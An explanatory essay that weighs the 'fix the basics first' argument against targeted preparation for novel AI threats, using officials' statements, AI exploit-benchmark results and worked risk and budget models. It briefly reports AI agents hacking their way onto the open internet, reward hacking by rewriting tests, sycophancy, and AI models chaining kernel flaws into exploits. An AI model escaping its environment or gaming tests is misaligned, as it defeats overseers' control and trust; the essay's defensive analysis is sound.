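# "Fix the Basics First" as an Argument Against Preparing for Novel AI Threats

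## The argument and the forms it takes

"Fix the basics first" is a common reply to warnings about new harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible. Those who give it argue that money and attention should go to fixing ordinary weaknesses that already hurt people, such as out-of-date software, inadequate public health services and the visible faults of today's AI models. They make the argument in cybersecurity, in biosecurity (protection against dangerous organisms, natural or man-made) and in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

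The basics are established measures against known, common failures. A novel threat is a harm that AI makes possible for the first time, or makes so much cheaper or faster that past experience is a poor guide to it. Targeted preparation, such as building a detector for AI-cloned voices, is aimed at one novel threat and would have little point if that threat never came.

Officials gave a clear version of the reply at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington on 8–10 September 2026. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, told a panel that "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday" will prevent attacks over the next 18 months, according to Geller (2026), in *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*. He granted that AI was making attackers faster and more capable, but said that how they get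 in had not changed. David Imbordino, who directs cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in the same report that "AI can't outrun the basics." Catriona Robinson, the head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, said that knowing your equipment, retiring old technology and patching faster all help "irrespective of the adversary". Her British counterpart, Richard Horne, said AI was exposing the organisations that had neglected these measures.

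In biosecurity, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by the virus researcher Kaelber (2026), argues that the most important part of defence against AI-assisted biological attack is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific measures added. In alignment, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), quotes her remark and several like it.

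### What the basics are

In January 2026 the FBI published ten measures that it wanted every organisation to adopt. The measures, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Winter SHIELD*, are deliberately unexciting. They include stronger logins, a programme for managing software flaws, a schedule for retiring obsolete machines, offline backups, protected logs, fewer administrator accounts and a rehearsed plan for incidents.

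Patching means installing the fixes that a software maker issues for flaws in its product. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A code sent by text message is a weaker form of this proof, and *FBI Launches Operation Winter SHIELD*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes the FBI's advice to replace such codes with physical security keys or with passkeys tied to one device. Least privilege, the principle behind cutting the number of administrators, means giving each person and program only the access the job requires, which limits what a thief can reach with one stolen account. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a fix. Patching does not help against a zero-day until the fix arrives, but least privilege and good backups may still limit the damage.

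The biosecurity basics are disease surveillance, laboratories, vaccines and the supply chains that deliver them. Synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check whether an order matches a dangerous organism or toxin, is harder to classify. Many makers do it voluntarily, according to Scientific American. It resembles the basics because it is older than today's AI models, but it would be of little use if nobody ever tried to order the parts of a weapon.

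For alignment, the basics are routinely testing current models and fixing the faults this reveals. One such fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Another is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut its trainers did not intend, such as rewriting the tests its code was supposed to pass. Here too, present repairs and targeted preparation overlap. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people who speak of alignment often have different harms in mind and so want different technical work. Research on reducing sycophancy repairs a present fault and may also lower the chance of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over society to AI systems in small steps.

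### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most present harm comes from ordinary failures.
2. The novel threat is unproven.
3. Work on the novel threat and work on the basics compete for the same resources.
4. The basics would cover the novel threat anyway.
5. Targeted preparation can wait.

Few people rely on all five, and no single kind of evidence could settle them together.

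According to an FBI figure reported by ASHE, an American society of hospital engineers, roughly 95% of breaches exploit at least one weakness covered by the ten measures. Hostile states have more advanced methods but rarely need them, because stolen passwords and unpatched machines are so easy to find. The figure is good evidence about where harm comes from now, but it is a share of breaches and doesn't measure how much damage each one did. An intruder who used a weak password might also have found another way in if the password had been strong. And if attackers take the easiest route, past attacks mostly show which route was easiest, and are a poor guide to what the same people would do once that route was closed.

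Whether a novel threat is unproven depends on tests of AI models and controlled experiments, and the answer goes out of date quickly. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence on AI and biological weapons as "limited and contested", but it also cited a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology procedures. Kaelber, writing a year later, treats AI-designed viruses that scientists have grown in the laboratory as a fact to plan around. He also thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, though he does not think AI can invent a virus from nothing. The biologist Claus Wilke is more dismissive. He thinks physics and biology make it unlikely that a virus would be both highly lethal and highly contagious, a view that Belshaw (2026) reports with approval in *AI-engineered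 superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

Whether a sceptic can fairly call an AI threat unproven depends on the threat. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might, within 6 to 12 months, build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) able to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the exchange. It also reports the objection of Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, that the most capable models run only on specialised machines in datacentres and so could not copy themselves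 into the wild. But what prompted the article was a run of incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked their way onto the open internet. A sceptic can fairly call the botnet unproven, but those incidents have already happened.

Evidence on whether old and new work compete has to come from budgets, surveys of how staff spend their time, and past programmes, such as the American bioterrorism programmes of the 2000s, which critics accused of taking resources from everyday public health. Both kinds of work can also lose funding at once. In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, the head of the vaccine alliance complains that donor governments are cutting development aid in favour of conventional defence. Those cuts weaken preparation for both natural and engineered outbreaks, and talking less about AI would not reverse them.

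The claim that the basics would cover a novel threat depends on coverage, the share of the threat's expected harm that a defence built for something else would also prevent. There are theoretical reasons to expect more or less coverage in a given case, and attack records provide some evidence. The most direct test is to try the new attack against the old defence and count how many attempts succeed.

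Whether targeted preparation can wait depends on how long a defence takes to build compared with how much warning there will be. Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument of this kind, the "argument from checkpoints". It holds that before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to automate the whole economy or hand over control of terrible weapons, and that they could stop at each step. That is reassuring if people recognise the checkpoint when they reach it and the remedy is quick. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Early work may go into safeguards that later prove infeasible or unnecessary, but for severe harms, waiting for conclusive evidence would be too late. The plan starts work on some risks now and defers others, on the reasoning that a safeguard is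 much easier to design once it is known how the dangerous capability will arise, and that safety research will speed up in the meantime. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences against AI-enabled bioweapons in place before the capability becomes undeniable.

If a threat is so poorly understood that it counts as unproven, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that existing defences would stop it. Someone who holds both premises needs a reason that applies whatever the details of the threat turn out to be, for instance that every intruder has to gain access to something, or that every epidemic virus has to pass from one person to another.

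People tend to reach this conclusion for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of steps. In it, five speakers hold that known dangers such as climate change and nuclear weapons outweigh existential risk from AI. Two argue that the danger is too distant or uncertain to be urgent, and two reject the predictions of doom as speculation. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that refuting one premise would not change the minds of many people who hold the conclusion.

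### Four forms

People use "fix the basics first" to argue for four different conclusions. In the strict-order form, no resources should go to the new threat until the old weaknesses are fixed. In the marginal form, the next pound does more good if it is spent on the basics. In the coverage form, fixing the basics is already the preparation for the new threat. In the distraction form, talking about the new threat harms work on the old ones.

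Read literally, "fix the basics first" is the strict-order form, which hardly anyone defends outright. None of the officials quoted from Billington did. Its problem is that the basics are never finished. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote of the FBI's ten measures that if they were easy to implement, "everyone would have them in place already". Software makers keep issuing patches and old machines keep falling out of support, so an organisation that waited to finish this work would never look at anything new.

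The marginal form concerns marginal value, the harm prevented by the next unit of money or effort rather than the average unit. It allows some spending on the new threat. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains a modest version, in which doubts about speculative threats from AI may make it "relatively more attractive" to work on poverty, global health or climate change.

A hypothetical example shows how these two forms differ. Suppose a hospital can spend money on patching or on detecting callers who use a cloned voice to impersonate the finance director. It patches its worst machines first, so the first £10,000 of patching prevents £80,000 of expected loss, and the next three instalments of £10,000 prevent £60,000, £40,000 and £20,000. The first £10,000 spent on voice detection prevents £30,000. The marginal form is therefore true for the first three instalments of patching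 but false for the fourth, which would prevent £10,000 less than voice detection. Unpatched machines would remain at that point, and patching them would still be worth the money, so a manager who insisted on strict order would keep patching and accept £10,000 more in expected loss.

The coverage form is false throughout the example, because a fully patched computer doesn't stop a clerk from believing a voice on the telephone. So it can be right to spend the next pound on the basics even though they don't protect against the new threat. The distraction form would also be false if an outside grant paid for the voice detector and nobody on the patching team had to work on it.

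Bilnoski's remark and Kaelber's argument both take the coverage form, though Kaelber allows for a few extra measures. Gavi's chief executive similarly says that, for public health, it may not matter whether a pathogen is man-made or deliberately released, because health services have to detect it and respond either way. She also wants new AI tools for detection, so she does not think existing defences are enough. By contrast, Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, accuses Washington of confusing pandemics with bioweapons. He cites, among other examples, Microsoft researchers' finding that AI tools could design dangerous proteins that evade existing screening.

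Swoboda and colleagues describe a close relative of the coverage form, the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human failings such as carelessness, ignorance or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. Since there is good reason to reduce them anyway, the conclusion is that there is little need for special work on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues mainly doubt this last step, because finding out which failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios, the work the argument was meant to make unnecessary. They add that a defender who answers every counterexample by finding some human failing behind it is left with a claim that is trivially true and gives no guidance. The coverage form has the same problem if any measure that works against a new threat is relabelled a "basic",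 because it can then never be wrong and no longer helps anyone decide what to buy.

The distraction form of the argument is that preparing for novel AI threats takes money and attention away from existing problems. It appears in Geller's headline and in Robinson's advice at the summit to "resist the breathless rush to grab the sexy new tools". In Johnson's article, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be hardening their systems. Several critics of AI companies made a similar argument in 2023 about bias and misinformation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes one way this distraction could happen. If a field defines its subject as future catastrophe alone, projects on present harms automatically get lower priority, and experts on those harms lose their place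 in the political discussion.

This claim is about the effects of talking about a threat, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. It can also be false when the coverage form is true. According to Gavi's chief executive, fear of bioweapons in the hands of small groups led the 2026 Munich Security Conference, which is usually about geopolitics and war, to turn to the neglected subject of global health security. If she is right, alarm about the new threat drew attention to the old defences.

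### Advocates who expect rapid change

People who argue for the basics can also take AI seriously. On 22 June 2026, eleven weeks before the Billington summit in September, the heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, to transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The FBI did not sign, but at least five of the six signatories spoke at the summit, including Horne, Imbordino and Robinson.

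Their practical advice in June was to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers, so slow patching is more dangerous than it used to be. This version of the argument for the basics no longer relies on the premise that the novel threat is unproven, and it is stronger as a result.

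Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, made much the same argument at Billington. He said AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" and blamed long neglect of basic security, but he also spoke of governments "buying time" in a race where whoever falls behind will struggle to catch up (CyberScoop, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*).

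These officials do not claim that the basics will stop every attack. The June signatories told business leaders to expect new zero-days and to assume that some breaches will occur, so their list includes rehearsal, containment and recovery as well as patching.

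## When a defence against known threats also stops new ones

Basic defences can give anything from no protection to nearly complete protection against a new threat. A defence built for a known threat also stops a new one if the new threat passes through the point the defence guards and arrives at a speed and scale the defence can handle, and if the attacker cannot simply take another route.

### The three conditions

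Hospitals keep offline backups because criminals encrypt their files and demand payment for the key. If an AI agent runs the next such attack, it still has to encrypt the files, and the hospital can still restore them from the backup. If the agent instead copies the patients' records and threatens to publish them, the backup offers no protection, because the attack doesn't depend on the hospital losing access to its files.

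New attacks on software mostly pass through familiar points. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Many of the flaws were previously unknown, but the exploits used techniques that human attackers already knew well. This supports Bilnoski's remark that AI has not changed how attackers get in, but it doesn't settle whether the old defences can cope with the speed and number of attacks, or whether attackers will find a way round them.

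A security team that can investigate 200 alerts a day will be overwhelmed by 2,000, even if it has seen every kind of alert before. Carlini and colleagues expect a rise of this sort and think most teams will be unable to hire enough people to handle it, so they recommend giving much of the sorting and summarising to AI models. That could make the volume manageable again, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that developing AI for defence may also speed up attack.

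AI agents given one flaw to exploit sometimes attack through another. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. Each agent received a flaw, an input that triggered it, and two hours to turn it into an attack that retrieved a hidden code. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the flaw it was given. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it retrieved the code 226 times when attacks through other weaknesses are included. Repairing only the listed flaws would have stopped at most 157 of the 226 attacks, or 69%, and perhaps fewer, since an agent that found its first route closed might have looked for a second. The test used old versions of the software, so installing every update would probably have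 closed some of the other routes too.

This last condition matters only when the threat is deliberate. An asteroid doesn't change course to avoid detection. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) notes that a deliberate enemy can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them.

### Friction and barriers

Defences stop attackers in two ways. Friction makes an attack slow or tedious, while a barrier makes it impossible without a new discovery. Friction has protected many systems because few people have the skill to break into them, and those who do have other things to do.

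Carlini and colleagues think that defences that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may need rethinking, because many copies of a language model running at once get through the tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that rely mainly on friction to become considerably weaker, and hard barriers to remain important. One of their examples of a hard barrier is address randomisation, which loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what he is overwriting.

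The reported times and costs explain why defences that rely on friction weaken first. Turning a published fix into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Mythos Preview did it for one complicated pair of Linux flaws in under a day, for less than $2,000. A defence that adds a week of dull work deters a criminal who would have to pay an expert for that week, but it hardly deters one who can leave a program running overnight. More machine hours don't get an attacker past a barrier, so the attacker has to find another method.

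Sometimes Mythos Preview avoided the tedious work. In the FreeBSD operating system, it found a flaw that an attacker could reach only by supplying a number that depended on the server's identity and start time. The attacker could in principle try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. But Mythos Preview noticed that on many such servers, one request, sent without logging in, returned enough information to work out the number in a few guesses.

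Barriers are not permanent either. On Linux, Mythos Preview defeated address randomisation by first using a different flaw to read the kernel's memory, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two, three or four flaws into one working attack. The more common such additional flaws are, the less protection a barrier of this kind gives. But the same tests also provide the best evidence for layered defences. Mythos Preview found some Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered protections.

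Anthropic sells AI models, and it withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when it published these results. However, outside evidence supports the central claim. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) is less certain how large the advance was, because the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. If cheaper models can do the same work, friction is a less reliable defence, because more people can afford to attempt it.

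Some measures that slow human attackers also slow AI agents, which have to wait out a 15-minute account lockout just as a human does. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that defenders can slow attackers on purpose by locking accounts, limiting how fast files can leave a network or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Patching against the clock

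When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Users then have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when one side speeds up.

Suppose the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack on it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so that if no attack has come yet, one is as likely to come tomorrow as it was on the first day. The chance of an attack within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/60). If an organisation takes 30 days to patch, attackers will reach about 39% of flaws before it fixes them. If AI cuts the mean to 2 days and the organisation still takes 30, attackers will reach all but about three flaws in ten million. The share depends only on the ratio of the patching time to the mean time to attack, so the organisation would have to patch in 1 day to return to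 39%.

| Time taken to patch | Share attacked first, mean 60 days | Share attacked first, mean 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 7 days | 11% | 97% |
| 1 day | 2% | 39% |

Cutting the patching delay from 30 days to 7 helps a lot against slow attackers but gains about 3 percentage points against fast ones. Against fast attackers, most of the benefit comes only when the delay is down to a day or two, so "patch faster" can be the right advice and still achieve little if the delay doesn't fall that far.

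The calculation leaves out zero-days, and it overstates the risk by treating the first attack anywhere as an attack on this organisation. The real intervals have to come from attack records, but a sharp fall in their mean is plausible. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it picked out 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to turn on automatic updates wherever possible and treat security fixes as urgent, and they want software makers to ship fixes sooner.

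### Many attempts

When each attempt takes less effort, an attacker can also make more of them. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and about 99% for 500. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can make 500.

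This assumes that the tries are independent, which at present they often aren't. Lohn observes that when a worm or a botnet repeats one technique against the same target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed, so 500 identical tries together have about a 1% chance of success. AI may change this by making each attempt different from the last.

He then asks how many extra defences would make up for the extra attempts. If each of n layers fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through all of them is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. Adding a layer multiplies each attempt's chance of success by p, whereas doubling the attempts at most doubles the overall risk. In the example above, a second layer that let through 2% of the attacks reaching it would bring the 500-try risk back to about 10%. Lohn also models layers that only delay an intruder until somebody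 notices. If attackers get past layers about as fast as defenders detect the attackers, roughly 20 layers keep the chance of a breach at one in a thousand against a million attempts, and roughly 35 do so against a trillion.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for the basics, because it means defenders don't have to match the attackers' growth. But it depends on companies actually adding the layers, since an attacker who invests at all will beat a defender who invests nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's earlier analysis of what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more.

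Layered defence also depends on attackers not learning. In the extreme case, an attacker fails once at each layer and then knows how to beat it, so 20 layers fall in 40 attempts. The defender must then rely on catching the intruder along the way. In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Against 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of even one breach is still below 5%. But if the chance of noticing each attempt falls to 2.5%, a breach becomes almost certain. In this model, protected logs, which are among the FBI's ten measures, therefore matter much more than they would if every layer reliably kept attackers out.

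### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply it to human extinction using three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover.

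The same calculation works for smaller disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has a 20% chance of a break-in this year, a 50% chance that a break-in spreads through its network and a 10% chance that it can't restore its systems afterwards. Its chance of a lasting loss is then 1%. Halving any one of the three reduces that to 0.5%, so the hospital should start with whichever it can halve most cheaply. As the easy improvements in one layer run out, money is better spent on another, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three.

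They make an exception for a layer of defence that is almost bound to fail. A large asteroid strike would cause global damage at once, so money for response would be better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or on securing food supplies. Other threats can also spread too fast for a response to work, but how fast is too fast depends on the responders, and better technology and institutions can speed them up.

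The framework suggests that the basics will cover most in response and resilience, which depend relatively little on how a disaster began. A hospital, for example, restores its files the same way no matter who encrypted them. Prevention depends on the cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that natural and engineered pandemics may call for different policies even if both spread in the same way and damage the same systems. Restricting access to dangerous information might stop a terrorist, but it wouldn't stop a virus from jumping from bats to people. So someone can accept that the basics cover most of the response to a new threat and still think that preventing it needs special work. The framework doesn't cover how to divide money between threats, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge.

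### Working on weaknesses instead of hazards

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) gives a more general reason for attending to ordinary weaknesses. It criticises research on existential risk for concentrating on spectacular hazards, and borrows a formula from disaster research in which risk is hazard × vulnerability × exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only if there are weak buildings (vulnerability) in an earthquake zone (exposure). A society that can't prevent earthquakes can still reduce the risk by strengthening its buildings.

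Several paths may lead to the same disaster, so blocking one may hardly change the chance that it happens. Liu and colleagues worry that a neat technical fix for a single hazard could even do harm, by letting politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. Reducing a vulnerability helps against every hazard that depends on it, including hazards nobody has thought of, and often brings benefits in ordinary times. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used Covid-19 to test and refine their model, and examined why international institutions had fallen short.

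This supports much of the case for the basics, but not all of it. The vulnerabilities on their list include public distrust of governments, the lack of effective global institutions and the world's reliance on a few staple crops, none of which can be fixed by installing updates. One of their examples of a narrow technical fix is better vaccine production, which Kaelber would count among the basics. They also make an exception for hazards so large that strengthening society would hardly help, and that people can address only at the source.

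The formula has a further weakness when the hazard is an intelligent attacker. An earthquake occurs regardless of which buildings are weak, but an attacker who looks for the weakest building will choose the hazard to suit its vulnerability. Strengthening one building may only lead him to attack another.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying these figures assumes that the layers fail independently, or that the figures already reflect any dependence between them, as the conditional probabilities in c × g × e do. That dependence is often easy to overlook.

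If two layers of defence each fail against 10% of attacks (the numbers are again invented) and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both. But if the same administrator account controls both layers, an intruder who steals it can turn both off. If that happens in 5% of attacks, more than 5% get through, even though each layer still fails against 10% overall. A third layer under the same account would make almost no difference, because that 5% would get through it too. Moving one layer out of the account's control would help far more. The FBI asks for *offline* backups because an intruder with administrator access can often delete a backup that is connected to the network.

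Liu and colleagues give larger-scale examples. Organisations all over the world had installed Intel chips with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, so they shared the same vulnerability. Fields planted with the same variety of a staple crop are vulnerable to the same engineered disease. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who admit that their model leaves out such interactions, advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that crews could not use the usual separate taxi route, and the rule that would have kept the two aircraft apart had lapsed.

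A protection can also be missing where it is needed. The FreeBSD flaw was an overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a block of memory can hold. Compilers often place a secret value beside such a block so that an overflow can be detected. Here the compiler was set to protect only blocks of text characters, and it left the secret value out because the programmer had declared the block as numbers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the kernel's address. The flaw lasted 17 years. Carlini and colleagues say they might have read the code and thought the flaw impossible to exploit, and that they learned otherwise only because the model tried.

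The headline scores in *ExploitGym* come from runs with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched these protections on, the AI agents succeeded much less often, but still sometimes. The protections predate AI agents, yet they partly defend against them. This is a reason to test defences as well as count them.

### Questions to ask of a basic

Anyone who says that a particular basic covers a particular new threat should be able to answer these questions.

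1. Which step of the new attack does it block, and could the attack succeed without that step?
2. Can it keep up with the speed and number of attacks expected?
3. If it works, where will the attacker go next, and what is guarding that route?
4. Does it make the attack impossible without a new discovery, or only slow? If only slow, will anyone notice the attacker in the meantime?
5. How many different attempts can the attacker afford, and does he learn from the ones that fail?
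6. What single theft, flaw or power cut would disable it along with the layers behind it?
7. Has anyone tried the new attack against it?

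## Whether the basics should come first

A basic defence can stop most of a new threat and still not be the best use of the next pound. Ordinary failures usually do more harm today than anything new, as advocates of the basics often point out, but spending another pound on the larger problem doesn't always reduce harm the most. That also depends on how much people have already spent on each problem.

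### Dividing a budget

Suppose a hospital's expected losses (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) over the next few years are M pounds from ordinary attacks and N pounds from one novel threat. The hospital spends its budget in equal units. The first unit spent on basics removes 40% of M and 40% × k of N. Here k is coverage, which is 0 if the basics do nothing against the novel threat and 1 if they work as well against it as against ordinary attacks. One unit spent on targeted preparation removes 50% of N and none of M. The percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores any interaction between the two defences.

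The first unit of basics prevents more harm than targeted preparation if

0.4M + 0.4kN > 0.5N, or M/N > 1.25 − k.

The hospital fixes its worst weaknesses first, so the second unit of basics does less. If it removes only 15% of M and 15% × k of N, it wins only if

0.15M + 0.15kN > 0.5N, or M/N > 3.33 − k.

| Coverage (k) | First unit of basics wins if M/N is above | Second unit of basics wins if M/N is above |
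|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.33 |

Suppose M is £1 million, N is £500,000 and k is 0.5. The first unit of basics prevents £500,000 of loss and targeted preparation prevents £250,000, so the hospital should buy the basics first. A second unit of basics would prevent only £187,500, so targeted preparation should come next, even though ordinary attacks still cost more than the novel threat. In practice the defences would overlap. If the first unit of basics had already reduced the novel loss to £400,000, and targeted preparation could halve only that amount, it would prevent £200,000, still slightly more than the second unit of basics.

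Going from no coverage to complete coverage lowers both thresholds by 1, which is most of the first threshold but less than a third of the second. Telling a badly run hospital that the basics will also protect it from AI-assisted attacks is therefore good advice even if coverage is modest. For a well-run hospital, the same advice is right only if M/N is much larger, however good the coverage is.

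Much of the disagreement is about the size of N. A sceptic who thinks the novel threat is a tenth as likely would put N at £50,000, which makes M/N 20, and then the basics should come first in both cases. Calling a threat unproven is therefore a relevant objection, but it settles the matter only if it lowers N a lot.

Neglected work often requires little effort at first because nobody has done the easiest parts yet. But people sometimes neglect a problem because they don't know what to do about it. If the first unit of targeted preparation removed only 2% of N, the hospital should buy the second unit of basics first.

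### The lowest stretch of the wall

Economics offers some support for dealing with the worst weakness first. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the different ways people's contributions to something they share, such as a flood defence, can combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this to computer security, using a city wall as an illustration. In the "total effort" case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, so every builder's work helps. In the "weakest link" case, the enemy will climb over the lowest stretch, so only work on that stretch helps. In the "best shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so one good wall is enough.

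Many computer networks resemble the weakest-link case, because an intruder needs only one way in. Money spent on stronger defenses is then wasted until the weakest one is improved. This is the best justification for fixing the basics strictly first, but the weakest point may not be an old problem. In a hospital with fully patched software, it may be a clerk who trusts a cloned voice, and the hospital should then deal with voice cloning first.

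Varian also asked how much effort each person would choose to make. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the person with the least reason to bother, so that person's effort determines how safe everyone is. If effort is more burdensome for some people than for others, a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant, which makes the system less reliable. This supports pressing the laggards to fix the basics, as the officials at Billington did. Varian found that making people pay for any failure would not generally produce the right amount of effort, but that a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they fell below a set standard of care, can. A list such as the FBI's ten measures could serve as that standard.

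In the best-shot case, by contrast, it is usually efficient to leave the work to those who can do it most cheaply. Some targeted preparation is like this. If one laboratory develops a vaccine, or one company learns to detect cloned voices reliably, everyone else can use the result. Thousands of hospitals can then concentrate on the basics while a few specialists prepare for the new threat, so "basics first" may be good advice for nearly every hospital and still be bad policy for a country.

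Varian then added an attacker. Each side compares the cost of its effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, he keeps attacking and the defender has to make the greatest effort he can. Suppose the ratios are 0.2 for the defender and 0.3 for the attacker. If AI halves the attacker's costs, his ratio falls to 0.15, and the defender now has to make that greatest effort. So in this model AI can be a reason to spend much more on the basics even if it creates no new kind of attack.

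### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of how much a firm should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm holds some information, such as a customer list. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack on it would succeed. L is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss from a successful one, so the firm's expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), and each further pound reduces it by less than the one before. The net benefit of spending z is

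[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the next pound prevents exactly one pound of expected loss. One formula that Gordon and Loeb consider for the remaining risk is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β,

where α and β describe how effective the spending is. For a worked example with invented numbers, let L be £1 million, v 40%, α 1/100,000 and β 1. The best amount to spend is then £100,000. It cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 40% to 20% and the expected loss from £400,000 to £200,000. A second £100,000 would cut the chance only to about 13% and prevent about £67,000 of loss, so it would cost more than it saved. The firm should stop there, although one attack in five would still succeed.

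So even if ordinary attacks were the only threat, a firm that spends sensibly would leave some weaknesses unfixed. By this reasoning, an organisation that won't consider new threats until it has fixed every old weakness will spend money on fixes that cost more than they save.

A firm also shouldn't always begin with its most vulnerable information, because that may be extremely expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb show this with a second formula, S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1). With the same L and α as before, spending £100,000 squares the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance was 50%, it falls to 25%, and the firm saves £250,000. If it was 99%, it falls only to about 98%, and the firm saves £9,900. The firm also saves £9,900 if the chance was 1%. In the last two cases, spending less wouldn't pay for itself either. An obsolete machine that nobody writes fixes for any more may be like the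 99% case. It is an obvious weakness, but the money might do more good elsewhere.

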